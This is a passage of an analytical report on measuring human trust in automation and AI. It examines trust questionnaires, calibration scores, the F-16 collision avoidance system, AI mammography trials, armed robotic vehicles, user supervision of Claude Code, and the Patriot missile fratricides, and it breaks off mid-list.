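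McGrath, Lack and colleagues tested the Jian scale in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025). In their first study, 270 people read about a self-driving car, a shopping assistant or a medical app that had performed either well or badly. Trust scores were much higher when the system had performed well (*d* between 1.6 and 1.9), and they strongly predicted whether people said they would follow its recommendations. McGrath and colleagues conclude that the scale is valid and offer a three-item version for use during tasks.

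This is good evidence that the scale can tell a good system from a bad one, but the bad systems were very bad. The shopping assistant, for example, had put its user on a six-month phone plan with poor reception and too little data. A tester may want to know whether a crew has noticed that an update lowered a detector's success rate from 95% to 90%, and the scale may not be sensitive enough to show that. The participants were also imagining what they would do rather than doing it.

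A questionnaire is *sensitive* if its score changes when trust changes. Razin and Feigh report that an early scale by Muir was not very sensitive to changes during an interaction. *Sensitivity of Self-Report Measures of Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2025, with a later corrigendum) raises the related concern that existing surveys may miss changes specific to teams of people and autonomous agents, because researchers developed those surveys for trust between people or trust in automation.

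### How well researchers have checked the scales

Razin and Feigh collected 173 experiments from the period up to June 2021 and found 62 different trust questionnaires. In a third of the experiments, the researchers had written their own questionnaire, often borrowing items from existing ones. About one experiment in eight used a single question. This variety makes results hard to compare, because a rise in "trust" may mean different things in different experiments.

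About a quarter of the questionnaires came with no published check of whether they gave consistent answers or measured what they were supposed to. For another quarter, the only check was Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely the answers to different items agree. Items can have a high alpha without being about trust, and twelve questions about how smart the aircraft looks would probably have one. Just over half of the multi-factor scales had at least some evidence of both consistency and validity, compared with 17% of single-factor scales.

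Researchers often use the Jian scale to measure trust in a system's performance, but its developers based it on trust between people. They had 30 students judge how closely words were related to trust, both between people and in machines, then grouped the words into clusters. They based the final scale on the clusters for people, although the clusters for machines were different. "Integrity" was no longer grouped with "honour" for machines, perhaps because a machine with integrity is one that holds together. The developers also dropped words such as "competence" and "predictable", which people did not associate strongly enough with either trust or distrust. As a result, the scale contains a good deal about deception and harm. Razin and Feigh warn that asking people about deception can make them suspicious.

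Nevertheless, Razin and Feigh find that the better scales are converging. Under different names, these scales measure beliefs about whether a system can do the job (correlation with general trust of 0.47), whether it will follow the rules people expect (0.40), and whether it supports the user's goals (0.37). If that is right, a reliability test provides evidence about the most important of these beliefs, but only by a narrow margin. The figures are provisional, since more than half of the relationships they examined rest on a single source.

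General trust also correlated strongly (0.63) with people's intention to use a system. Like the finding by McGrath and colleagues, this mainly shows that answers to one set of questions predict answers to another, which is an easier test than the aviators' behaviour.

### A questionnaire for soldiers

Most people who helped to validate the standard scales were civilians or young military personnel with little experience of operations. The scales contain nothing about whether a robot might shoot someone on its own side. Researchers at the US Army's Picatinny Arsenal therefore tried to write a questionnaire about armed AI systems for the soldiers who would use them. Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues (2025) describe the work in *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems*. They collected data from 114 soldiers, mostly infantry, at six events:

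| Event | Soldiers | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Table-top exercise | 13 | Planned attacks without robots, then with the robots expected by 2030 and 2040 |
| Drone demonstration | 10 | Watched four drone systems, took them apart and heard why some had failed |
| Virtual environment | 26 | Used a simulated armed drone and an armed four-legged robot |
| Force-on-force exercise | 18 | Fought mock battles over three weeks, with 11 of them deploying an armed drone |
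| Engineering integration event | 23 | Used a four-legged robot and AI mission-planning software in platoon exercises |
| Live fire | 24 | Dropped training rounds from a drone (18) or used an armed four-legged robot (6) |

In the later events, soldiers faced failures that no experimenter had planned. The live drone exercise ended when all three drones broke. The four-legged robot malfunctioned, and only four of its six users managed to adjust its sights and complete a round of practice.

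Mezzacappa and colleagues consulted experienced soldiers at West Point, the army's officer academy, to write the questionnaire. In many of the questions, they compared the AI with a "battle buddy", a fellow soldier one relies on in combat. They asked whether the AI would stay concealed, avoid firing on its own side, provide covering fire, guard a flank, and carry out an order to kill without close supervision. Soldiers answered with ratings from 1 to 5, true-or-false responses and short explanations.

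The researchers then used factor analysis to check what the questionnaire measured. Factor analysis starts from the pattern of people's answers. If soldiers who say that a robot keeps to the mission plan also tend to say that it works properly, one underlying opinion may be behind both answers. The analysis looks for a small number of such opinions, called factors, that could account for the whole pattern:

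answer = (loading 1 × factor 1) + (loading 2 × factor 2) + … + whatever is left over.

A *loading* shows how strongly an answer depends on a factor. A negative loading means that people who agree with the question tend to have a low value of the factor. The researcher names each factor by reading the questions with the largest loadings on it and deciding what they have in common.

If a questionnaire measures trust as a single quantity, most of its questions should load on one factor. If trust has several parts, there should be a factor for each, and the parts should make sense together. Mezzacappa and colleagues found four factors. One concerned whether the device followed the mission plan and worked, another whether it was negligent or dangerous, and a third how it compared with a soldier. The fourth consisted of positive questions about trust but, strangely, had negative loadings. They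 concluded that the questionnaire may not measure trust clearly, perhaps partly because some questions were confusing, including some that asked two things at once.

The positive questions about trust were grouped separately from the questions about whether the device works, whether it is dangerous, and whether it is as good as a soldier. If trust were made up of those opinions, one would expect them to be closely related to it. This separation is probably a bigger problem than the negative sign, since an analyst can reverse the sign of a whole factor without changing its meaning.

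The small sample is another possible explanation. The analysis used data from 67 soldiers at three of the six events, and Razin and Feigh count a sample of 75 as a weakness in an older scale. The soldiers also rated different devices. If they found an armed robot more dangerous than planning software, their answers to the questions about danger would be correlated because the devices differed, even if the answers did not reflect a common attitude among soldiers.

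A tester who wants a trust score should not just add up the answers to this questionnaire. If the total rises after a week's training, the soldiers may think the robot is safer, or they may think it follows the plan better but is just as dangerous. A commander would want to respond differently in each case. The tester could report the groups of questions separately, under names such as "perceived danger", and use an established scale alongside them. The comparison with a soldier is worth keeping whether or not it measures trust, because a commander deciding whether a robot or a soldier should guard a flank needs to know how his soldiers compare the two.

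### Scoring calibration

Even a perfect trust questionnaire would not show whether a person's trust was calibrated, because a Jian score of 5.2 and a reliability of 90% have no common unit. Greenberg and Marble propose comparing perceived with demonstrated reliability. A tester could do this by asking the operator how many of the next 100 boats she expects the classifier to get right. More often, researchers infer calibration from reliance. According to *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Benk and Sokol, 2026), researchers typically vary how trustworthy an AI is and measure how much people rely on it.

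The counts in this table are invented. Three operators each see the same 100 answers from the boat classifier, 80 right and 20 wrong. The classifier can give only two answers, so an operator who rejects a wrong one classifies the boat correctly.

| Operator's approach | Right answers accepted (of 80) | Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | Accepted overall | Boats right (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
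| Accepts four in five at random | 64 | 16 | 80% | 68 |
| Judges each answer fairly well | 76 | 4 | 80% | 92 |
| Accepts everything | 80 | 20 | 100% | 80 |

The overall acceptance rate is a poor measure of calibration. The operator who accepts at random relies on the classifier as often as it is right, yet does worse than the one who accepts everything. It is more useful to measure over-reliance, the share of wrong answers that an operator accepts, and under-reliance, the share of right answers that she rejects. These rates are 20% and 5% for the operator who judges each answer, compared with 80% and 20% for the one who accepts at random.

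A tester can summarise how well an operator tells right answers from wrong ones by subtracting the acceptance rate for wrong answers from the rate for right ones. The result is 75 percentage points for the operator who judges each answer, and zero for both the one who accepts everything and the one who rejects everything. Because those two operators get the same score, testers should report the two error rates alongside it.

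Measuring these scores precisely takes many wrong answers from the classifier. An operator who accepts 4 out of 20 wrong answers has an over-reliance rate of 20%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 6% to 44%. If the classifier were right 99% of the time, an operator would have to see about 2,000 boats to encounter 20 wrong answers.

An operator who accepts a system's recommendation may not be relying on it, since she may have reached the same conclusion herself. Testers can record her answer before she sees the recommendation and count only the cases where the two differ. But answering first may make her more critical of the recommendation than she would be on an ordinary watch, as experiments on cognitive forcing suggest.

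Another difficulty is that a sensible operator can accept a wrong answer if nothing on her screen suggested it was wrong. Benk and Sokol discuss a proposal by Guo and colleagues to compare people with an ideal decision-maker, which would avoid blaming her for mistakes nobody could have caught. The comparison requires the tester to say how bad each outcome is, for example by deciding how many innocent fishing boats the navy should be willing to stop to catch one smuggler.

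### Whether to measure trust at all

None of the calibration scores above requires asking anyone about trust. *Why the Trust in Autonomy Paradigm Should be Abandonned*, an undated essay by a former experimenter at the US Army Research Laboratory, argues that researchers should stop focusing on trust. The essay accepts that trust exists but argues that a person's level of trust at any moment is irrelevant to the team's performance. Some people rely too much on systems they say they distrust, and others hardly use systems they say they trust. Even if trust did correspond to use, the essay argues, nobody can measure it in real time or reliably control it.

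The essay proposes predicting and influencing people's decisions directly. In one experiment, engineers built a driving simulator that predicted whether a driver would use an automated assistant and displayed a signal if it calculated that the predicted choice was the worse one. When drivers followed the signal, their performance improved and their workload fell. These results are encouraging, but drivers may have followed the signal mostly when the right choice was easy. Comparing drivers who had the signal with drivers who did not would be a fairer test.

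The essay is right that a tester who can observe reliance should not use a questionnaire as a substitute, but its claim that trust is irrelevant to performance goes too far. In Lee and Moray's pasteurisation experiments, trust, self-confidence and individual bias together predicted the use of automation quite well. Trust may be one of the causes of that use even if it predicts little alone.

Benk and Sokol have a different complaint, which also applies to measuring reliance. They imagine a hiker in fog who comes to a fork in the trail. An AI tool correctly tells him that the left path is shorter. He takes it, a storm breaks where there are no trees for shelter, and he slips and injures his head. He relied on a correct recommendation, so a calibration score would count this as a success. But he might have done better to wait for the fog to clear, turn back or ask a more experienced hiker.

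Benk and Sokol distinguish "small-world" problems, in which the options and possible outcomes are known, from "large-world" problems, in which people may not know what could happen or even what they want. Calibration assumes that there is a correct answer to compare the AI with, that this standard stays the same, and that someone has already settled the goals and options. These assumptions can fail in a large-world problem. For example, an AI might change what its user wants, and so change the standard for judging its advice. Benk and Sokol propose that people and AI work together on the goals and the method of deciding as well as on the final choice.

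Their argument is narrower than their title. They accept that calibration is useful for well-defined problems and say that trust is not irrelevant. Whether the camera picture contains a boat is a small-world question, and the scores above suit it. Whether to send the only patrol vessel to investigate, or which patient a medic should treat first, is closer to the hiker's problem. For these decisions, a high calibration score is weak evidence that the choice was good.

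But their alternative still requires trust. If the tool had listed shelter, speed and the option of waiting, the hiker would still have had to decide whether to rely on that list. Benk and Sokol also admit that it is hard to judge a decision by how someone made it. Few people would call the hiker's choice a success after his injury, however carefully he had made it.

Razin and Alexander answer the doubters by pointing to what can happen when nobody measures trust. Their main example is the Patriot missile crews who shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003 after being trained to trust the system. The example is a strong argument for finding out how crews respond to a wrong output before they go to war, but a weaker one for questionnaires. A high trust score from those crews would have been hard to interpret without also knowing what they did when the system was wrong.

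Razin and Alexander recommend combining questionnaires with behavioural and physiological measures. The best reason to include questionnaires is that behaviour alone often does not show what to fix. Suppose two crews both accept a false missile track in a test. One believes that the system never makes such mistakes, while the other has doubts but sees no way to check the track in the time available. Their reliance scores are identical, but the first crew needs to learn where the system fails, and the second needs a better display or more time. The tester has to ask the crews what they were thinking to find out which remedy each one needs.

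## Field studies of systems in use

Crews can best explain their reliance on a system when they have used it in their ordinary jobs. In 2012, Nhut Ho, Joseph Lyons and colleagues began interviewing people about the F-16 fighter's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS), which they had built, tested or flown. The system is unusual because it takes control of the aircraft without the pilot's permission.

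### The F-16's ground collision system

Fighter pilots sometimes fly undamaged aircraft into the ground, often because they are disoriented or have passed out from g-forces. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* attributes 75% of F-16 deaths to these crashes. Older systems only gave warnings, which could not help an unconscious pilot, and gave so many needless ones that pilots turned them off. In 2005–06, a Pentagon safety council found that the rate of these crashes had not changed despite numerous warning systems (Niedober, Ho and colleagues, 2014, *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust*).

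Auto-GCAS works in five steps:

1. It locates the aircraft on a stored digital map of the terrain.
2. It projects the aircraft's path over the map.
3. It builds a profile of the ground nearby.
4. It compares the path with the profile to see whether a crash is imminent.
5. If so, it rolls the wings level, pulls up hard at 5 g, and hands back control once the aircraft is clear.

Auto-GCAS was designed to prevent up to 98% of historical crashes. But pilots can switch it off, so the protection also depends on their leaving it on. If they switched it off for half of their flying, it would prevent at most 49%.

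Needless activations were the obvious reason to switch the system off. Fighter pilots often fly low on purpose, and real emergencies are so rare that, as with the naval boat detector, even a low rate of false alarms would produce far more interruptions than rescues. The designers therefore ranked their aims, putting avoiding harm to the pilot or aircraft first, staying out of the way of the mission second, and avoiding the ground third.

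The engineers ran flight tests in 1997 to find out when pilots would consider an automatic recovery a nuisance. Pilots flew towards terrain and pulled up at their own comfort limit. They then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up sooner or later than they meant to. Earlier efforts had defined a nuisance by height above the ground, but the engineers found that time worked better. Pilots would accept an automatic recovery if it began no more than 1.5 seconds before the last moment when a hard pull-up would still clear the ground.

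Height was a poor measure because the height an aircraft loses in a given time depends on how steeply it is descending. At 250 metres per second, an aircraft loses about 33 metres in 1.5 seconds if it is descending at 5 degrees, and about 325 metres if it is diving at 60 degrees. A safety margin of 325 metres would constantly interrupt pilots flying low, but a margin of 33 metres would leave only about 0.15 seconds to spare in the steep dive. The engineers' 1.5 seconds had to cover every error in the map, the sensors and the predicted path.

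Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, interviewed 15 test pilots at Edwards Air Force Base for 20 to 60 minutes each, after an online survey. The pilots gave four reasons for trusting Auto-GCAS, and the 98% figure covers only one of them. Their main reason was that the system avoided false alarms. They also mentioned how well it had prevented crashes in tests, the two arrows on their display that move together as an activation approaches, and the recovery manoeuvre, which matched how they had learned to fly.

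These pilots were far from typical, since they tested aircraft for a living and had extensive experience of the system. They also gave their views at the end of a development process that had begun in the 1980s. ASASI's *Distrust of Automation* (2021), a set of slides on aviation safety, describes "fierce resistance" from pilots despite the lives at stake. By the time of the interviews, 65% of the test pilots surveyed were comfortable with a system that does the whole job and then tells the pilot what it did. So were 80% of the 15 engineers whom Niedober and colleagues surveyed. The engineers said they had started with "healthy skepticism", withholding trust until the test data justified it.

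### Pilots saved, and pilots who hear about it

The Air Force began fielding Auto-GCAS in September 2014. *AFOSR Study Evaluates Trust in Autonomous Systems* (Lachance, 2015) describes the plan for a four-year study of ordinary F-16 pilots, with a large survey and visits to bases in the United States, Italy and South Korea. *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Ho, Sadler and colleagues, 2017) reports on the first year of interviews. Pilots generally thought well of the system but remained somewhat sceptical, and they tended to blame its faults on hardware. Their trust increased because the system performed reliably and had saved lives.

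Ho and colleagues concluded that pilots trusted the system appropriately, which is encouraging, but their conclusion rests on what pilots told interviewers. Records of how often and why pilots switched the system off would be stronger evidence. The pilots' habit of blaming hardware could be good diagnosis or a way of excusing a system they had come to like.

Most pilots have to judge Auto-GCAS largely by what happens to other people. In an early survey of 142 operational pilots, only about 12% had experienced an activation. The first rescue became public in February 2015, when the system was credited with saving an F-16 over Syria. *Auto GCAS*, by the F-16's manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, has since reported 12 F-16s and 13 pilots saved. Some survivors tell their stories in person. Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* describes a trainee from an allied country who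 had passed out in flight and later met the squadron that tested the system.

These accounts are better evidence than most stories about technology, because when an aircraft pulls itself out of a dive while the pilot is unconscious, there is little doubt about what saved him. But thirteen rescues do not show how many crashes the system failed to prevent, or how often it interrupted a pilot who was in no danger. It is also unclear from the interviews how much trust came from the stories and how much from months of flying without needless interruptions.

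Lyons and colleagues worried that some pilots would trust the system too much. A pilot who believes it will always save him may fly more aggressively, and the arrows on the display show him how close he can go. Ho and colleagues found some support for this worry in the first year of interviews, which showed that the arrows could change how pilots fly on operations.

The danger is probably small in an aircraft that has Auto-GCAS. If the system prevents 98% of crashes, pilots would have to get into fifty times as many dangerous situations before deaths returned to their old level. The danger is larger for a pilot who takes the same habits to an aircraft without the system. According to Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet*, all active F-22s and nearly all the Air Force's F-35As had it, but only about two-thirds of F-16s did.

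Auto-GCAS is a favourable case for building trust through testing. An unconscious pilot cannot recover alone, so relying on the software is clearly better in the emergencies it was built for. The pilot also only has to decide whether to leave it on. The naval operator with a boat classifier has to decide whether to rely on it for every boat, and sometimes her own answer is better. The pilots' acceptance of Auto-GCAS is therefore weak evidence that good test results would lead her to rely on the classifier at the right times.

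### Mammography in the clinic

Computer-aided detection software marks suspicious areas on a mammogram, and the radiologist has to decide whether each mark matters. Tate uses this software as an example of gains that disappeared outside the laboratory, citing Lehman and colleagues (2015) on clinical practice and Gur and colleagues (2008) on the "laboratory effect".

A laboratory effect would explain the lost gain only if it changed how much the software helped. If taking part in an experiment affected radiologists equally with and without the software, the difference between the two conditions would stay the same. But the software might help more in an experiment if, for example, a radiologist checked every mark carefully there but not at the end of a long list of patients.

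The mix of cases could produce the same pattern even if taking part in an experiment changed nobody's behaviour. Reader studies, in which radiologists interpret a prepared set of mammograms, usually include far more cancers than ordinary screening does. Suppose the software marks 80% of mammograms with cancer and 20% of those without (invented figures). If half the mammograms in the study show cancer, four marks in five are correct. In a screening programme with six cancers per 1,000 women, the same software would correctly mark about five women's mammograms and wrongly mark about 199, so only one mark in 42 would be correct. A radiologist would soon learn to dismiss most of the marks, and those she dismissed could not help her find cancers. Tate's examples don't show whether the mix of cases or the laboratory effect did more harm.

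### The MASAI trial

A Swedish trial, Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI), has since produced much better results with newer software. It randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. Jessie Gommers and colleagues report the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (2026).

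AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* describes a trial of women aged 40 to 74 in Sweden's national screening programme. For about half of them, commercial software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software also highlighted suspicious findings, as older software did.

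AI support cut radiologists' reading work by 44% and increased cancer detection by 29%, without increasing false positives, according to The ASCO Post's *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate*. If a share *s* of women have two readings and the rest have one, the average is 1 + *s* readings instead of 2, a saving of (1 − *s*)/2. A 44% saving therefore implies that about 12% of women had a reading by a second radiologist.

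Screening can find slow-growing cancers that would never have caused harm, so detecting more cancers is not necessarily a benefit. The trial's main outcome was therefore the rate of *interval cancers*, which are cancers that screening did not find and that doctors diagnose between rounds or within two years of a woman's last screening. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 with standard screening.

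AusDoc's headline presents this as a 12% cut, which overstates the result. With about 53,000 women in each group, the rates correspond to roughly 82 and 93 cancers, a difference that chance could easily produce. A rough 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.65 to 1.19, or from a 35% reduction to a 19% increase. The trial reported that AI support was "non-inferior", meaning that the results rule out its being worse by more than a margin chosen in advance. This is still valuable because AI support required little more than half the reading work.

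Subgroup results point the same way. Hall (2026), in *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*, reports a 16% lower rate of invasive interval cancers, and AusDoc reports 21% fewer large tumours. These are subsets of an already small number of cases, so chance could even more easily explain the differences.

MASAI may have succeeded where the older systems failed because its software is better. Its developers trained, validated and tested it on more than 200,000 mammograms. But the software also had a different role. The older systems added marks to a reading that a radiologist was already doing, so any benefit depended on how the radiologist responded to them. In MASAI, the trial's procedure used the risk score to set how many radiologists read each mammogram, so the women most likely to have cancer got extra attention without a radiologist having to decide whether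 to give it.

MASAI also made a different comparison, testing whether AI support could do as well as two radiologists per mammogram with less work. A trial that kept the number of readers the same would test whether the AI's marks help a radiologist see more.

The radiologists still had to judge the highlighted areas, and radiologists in controlled experiments have often followed wrong suggestions. Any cancers missed this way in MASAI would appear among the interval cancers, and the total was no worse than with standard screening. Measuring patients' outcomes, rather than opinions about the software, makes this check possible. However, the radiologists knew they were part of a trial, so the trial does not rule out a laboratory effect. The results also describe one version of one product within a well-organised national programme. The trial did not test what would happen if a hospital used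 the same software only to add marks.

### Robotic combat vehicles at Fort Carson

Trust in an immature system can be very different from trust in a mature one. In 2020 the US Army tested armed robotic vehicles at Fort Carson in Colorado, with soldiers controlling them from inside a modified armoured vehicle. *Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles* (Brewer, Baker and colleagues, 2022) covers 12 soldiers from one platoon. Eight operated the robotic vehicles or fired their guns, and four operated the crewed vehicles. They trained in simulation and then on the real vehicles before firing live ammunition.

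Four robotic-vehicle crews each completed seven scored engagements, in which evaluators timed how quickly they hit their targets. A crew needed at least 70 points out of 100 to qualify on an engagement. Three crews qualified on 20 of their combined 21 engagements. The fourth, which had the least experience, qualified on three of seven because it was slow to identify and destroy targets.

Someone who saw only the scores would conclude that most of the teams worked well. The soldiers' ratings of the robotic vehicle were much less favourable:

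| Agreement that the vehicle is... (1 to 7, neutral 4) | Vehicle operators | Gunners |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligent | 2.14 | 3.50 |
| Safe | 1.86 | 3.67 |
| Trustworthy | 1.57 | 3.50 |
| Capable of acting autonomously | 1.43 | 2.00 |

On average, operators rated their trust in the cameras and other systems for seeing around the vehicle at 26 out of 100, while gunners rated theirs at 51. Individual ratings varied widely, with standard deviations above 30 points.

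The scores and ratings are compatible because the soldiers did many tasks by hand. They were slow to adopt the new technology even after substantial training. They had good reasons to be cautious, since the displays had technical problems and the vehicle's speed was limited in autonomous mode. A crew that drives the robot by remote control and shoots well gets a good gunnery score, but that score is very little evidence that the autonomous functions work when soldiers use them.

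Trust may spread within a crew. The gunners rated the vehicle's autonomous driving poorly although they had not used it, and Brewer and colleagues suggest that the operators may have influenced them. If so, the twelve questionnaires contain fewer than twelve independent opinions, and a tester who trains only the person at the controls may miss a crewmate who is lowering that person's trust in the system.

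The researchers also analysed recordings from four gunnery runs. Words about perception, such as "look" and "heard", typically made up about 6–8% of what crews said during a run, but only about 4% in the lowest-scoring run. The researchers hope that counting such words could show how well a team is working without interrupting it. Four runs are far too few to establish this, and a crew that finds more targets has more to say about seeing them.

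### Pilots and uncrewed wingmen

The US Air Force is developing collaborative combat aircraft, uncrewed jets that will fly alongside crewed fighters and carry out tasks under a pilot's direction. When researchers asked F-16 and F-22 pilots about this idea in the 2010s, the pilots worried mainly about extra workload, reliability and the lack of a human decision-maker in the other aircraft. Real flights have started to show what the work is like, but the public record is mostly demonstrations and personal accounts.

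In a War on the Rocks essay, a test pilot who was on hand to override the software in flight tests compares the job to handling a dog. On the first live flight of the shared autonomy software on one of the aircraft, the aircraft only had to hold an altitude and speed while staying inside an area on a map, but it made an inappropriate turn. The pilot ordered a pre-planned heading to reduce the risk of another unexpected turn and a collision.

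The essay argues that this reaction will often be wrong in combat. With conventional software, crews can treat unexpected behaviour as a malfunction. The new software is supposed to find solutions that its operators haven't thought of, so a surprising move may be either a fault or a good idea. Without guidance on telling the two apart, pilots under stress will reject whatever they do not understand and lose much of the software's value. The author wants a manual for all such aircraft that rates each task by how hard it is for the software, expresses the risk as a probability, and accounts for how much attention the operator can spare.

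Part of this is a request for better test results. An overall success rate would not have helped the pilot decide about that turn, but a rate for staying inside an area of that shape might have. Even so, a probability for the task does not identify which turn is wrong, and judging each surprise on its merits takes time. The pilot had an expert on call during the only surprise the essay describes in detail, and was right to override it. A pilot in combat will have no expert and little time, so a habit of overriding surprises may remain sensible wherever the aircraft could hit someone.

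Other evidence is more limited. Airforce Technology describes a demonstration at Edwards in which a pilot sitting in an F-35 on the ground used a tablet to command an airborne MQ-20 drone, which stood in for a collaborative combat aircraft. The flight lasted 3.5 hours and showed that the communications and software worked together. The account includes no measure of the pilot's trust or of how often he accepted what the drone did.

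Wang (2025) and six co-authors reviewed over 200 hours of flight tests with an optionally piloted aircraft between 2021 and 2023, and used several models of trust to explain how trust rose and fell. Records covering several years are rare in this field. However, the study looked at trust during normal autonomous flight, so it does not show how crews would respond to a serious failure.

PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms* describes a simulator experiment in which 13 fighter pilots worked with several drones, one of them unreliable. Lyons, one of the researchers, said there was no evidence that bad experiences with one drone lowered the pilots' opinion of the others. This is consistent with functional specificity, although Lyons called for replication. The unreliable drone increased the pilots' workload, as the F-16 and F-22 pilots had feared.

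The US Navy expects its pilots to learn by flying with drones. In The War Zone's *Navy Fighter Pilots Need To Gain Trust In Pilotless Wingmen*, a speaker named Jbeily pointed to the debrief after a flight, when pilots can ask each other why they did something. It is unclear what would replace that conversation when the wingman is a drone. A recording would show what the drone did, but an explanation its software generates afterwards may not give the real reason.

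### How people supervise AI agents

Software companies can observe far more people than the armed forces can. Anthropic, an AI company, sells Claude Code, in which its Claude model writes software and runs commands on a user's computer. By default, Claude asks for permission before each action, but users can let it proceed without asking, which Anthropic calls auto-approval.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions. New users let Claude run with full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, as The Decoder reports. Among users with at least 750 sessions the figure was over 40%, according to the summary on jc-aiwiki. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people who had used it about ten times. (A turn is one stretch of work before Claude hands back to the user.)

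Experienced users auto-approve more and also interrupt more, probably because they supervise differently. Once they turn off approval requests, they can no longer refuse a bad action when Claude asks, so they have to interrupt to stop it. They may be watching the work as a whole instead of checking each step, which could be better or worse supervision depending on what they miss. The study's counts of interventions do not show whether people intervened at the right moments.

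Anthropic says the gradual change suggests "a steady accumulation of trust", but acknowledges that some users may have changed the settings to suit a preference for independence. Reliance could also have increased for other reasons, such as boredom with the requests. Similarly, the aviators' questionnaires did not predict their use of automation.

Anthropic also found that the 99.9th percentile of turn length, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January. The typical turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed.

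Anthropic concludes that people allow its models less freedom than the models could handle. It cites an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours. But that estimate is for a 50% success rate, and a user who declines to leave Claude alone with a job it will fail half the time is not undertrusting it. Anthropic also points out that the five hours measure how hard the task is for a person, not how long the model runs. The gap between five hours and 45 minutes therefore does not measure undertrust.

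Anthropic's later announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, says that users approve 97% of permission requests and suggests that approving them can become a habit. That is plausible, but most of the requests are probably for safe, routine commands, so a careful user would also approve nearly all of them. To tell habit from judgement, Anthropic would need to report how often users approve the harmful ones. The new default will also make later usage figures harder to interpret, because Claude will often work without manual approval for users who never chose that setting.

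### System, training, people and time

In most of these studies, several things that affect trust changed together, as happened with Auto-GCAS. DefenceTalk reports that the Air Force and its partners carried out more than 2,000 automatic recoveries in tests in 2010, and that engineers then made further adjustments, partly to reduce nuisance activations. After fielding, pilots gained experience and heard about rescues. New pilots, who may never have flown an F-16 without the system, also joined. If trust rose over those years, any of these changes could explain it.

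A change in who is using a system can look like a change in trust. In February 2026, Anthropic published auto-approval figures for people who had signed up after 19 September 2025. Anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then must have run about five a day or more, so these were unusually keen users. Suppose that 20 of every 100 new users always auto-approve and the other 80 never do. If 60% of the first group and 20% of the second reach 750 sessions, 12 of the 28 remaining users are auto-approvers. The auto-approval rate has risen from 20% to 43% without anyone coming to trust Claude more. Anthropic could check for this by following the same people from their first session to their 750th.

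The Fort Carson study had the opposite problem, too little variation, because all the soldiers came from one platoon and used the same early technology. Their low trust could have come from faults in the vehicles or from too little time to get used to the vehicles, and Brewer and colleagues mention both. An army would fix the vehicles in the first case and extend the training in the second. To find out which mattered more, it could give some crews an extra month of practice on unchanged vehicles.

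Random assignment is the best protection against these problems. MASAI assigned women to AI-supported screening at random, so differences between the women are unlikely to explain the results. But the trial tested the software, the highlighted findings and a rule for the number of readings together, so it cannot show which part produced the results. A third group in which the software set the number of readings but highlighted nothing would help separate the effects of these parts.

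The Air Force could, for example, randomise how it briefs squadrons on the collision protection system, though it could hardly assign pilots at random to fly without it. It could tell some squadrons about pilots the system had saved and others about its limits, then count how often each group switched the system off or flew close enough to the ground to bring the two arrows together.

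## Accident investigations of Patriot, the 737 MAX and Tesla Autopilot

Much of what people believe about overtrust comes from accidents. Experimenters cannot put a crew in real danger, and field researchers are rarely present when a dependable system fails. After accidents involving the Patriot missile system, the Boeing 737 MAX and Tesla's Autopilot, official investigators reconstructed in detail what people did when the system was wrong and lives depended on it.

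### Patriot's automatic mode

The US Army's Patriot system tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and fires interceptors at them, while a small crew supervises from a van. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, but in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it, so an operator who hesitates lets the shot go ahead.

Hawley, an Army psychologist who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s, describes the origin of its automatic mode in *Patriot Wars* (2017). Engineers adapted the mode from Safeguard, an earlier system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, in crowded airspace where it is much easier to misidentify objects. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode.

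That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews used automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles, which arrive too fast for people to control each step of an engagement. Analysts have disputed how many Scuds Patriot hit, and there were anecdotal reports of close calls with friendly aircraft, but the Army was very pleased with the system after the war. According to Hawley, the Army then reduced the crews' training and experience and kept using automatic mode.

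Patriot's job in the 2003 invasion of Iraq was to stop ballistic missiles, and its record against them would easily have passed a reliability test. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, called the missile defence a substantial success. Patriot units engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and the board counted eight of these engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success. Patriot had no assigned role against aircraft, although crews could fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars.

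### The Tornado

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, two Royal Air Force (RAF) Tornados were returning from Iraq to their base in Kuwait. As the second began its descent, a Patriot battery watching for ballistic missiles detected it. The system classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile heading straight for the battery. The battery also interrogated it using IFF ("identification friend or foe"), a radio system in which a friendly aircraft replies automatically with a code, but received no reply. The Patriot crew fired, killing both airmen.

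The RAF's board of inquiry found that the Patriot crew had followed the rules for self-defence. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) lists the board's eight contributory factors:

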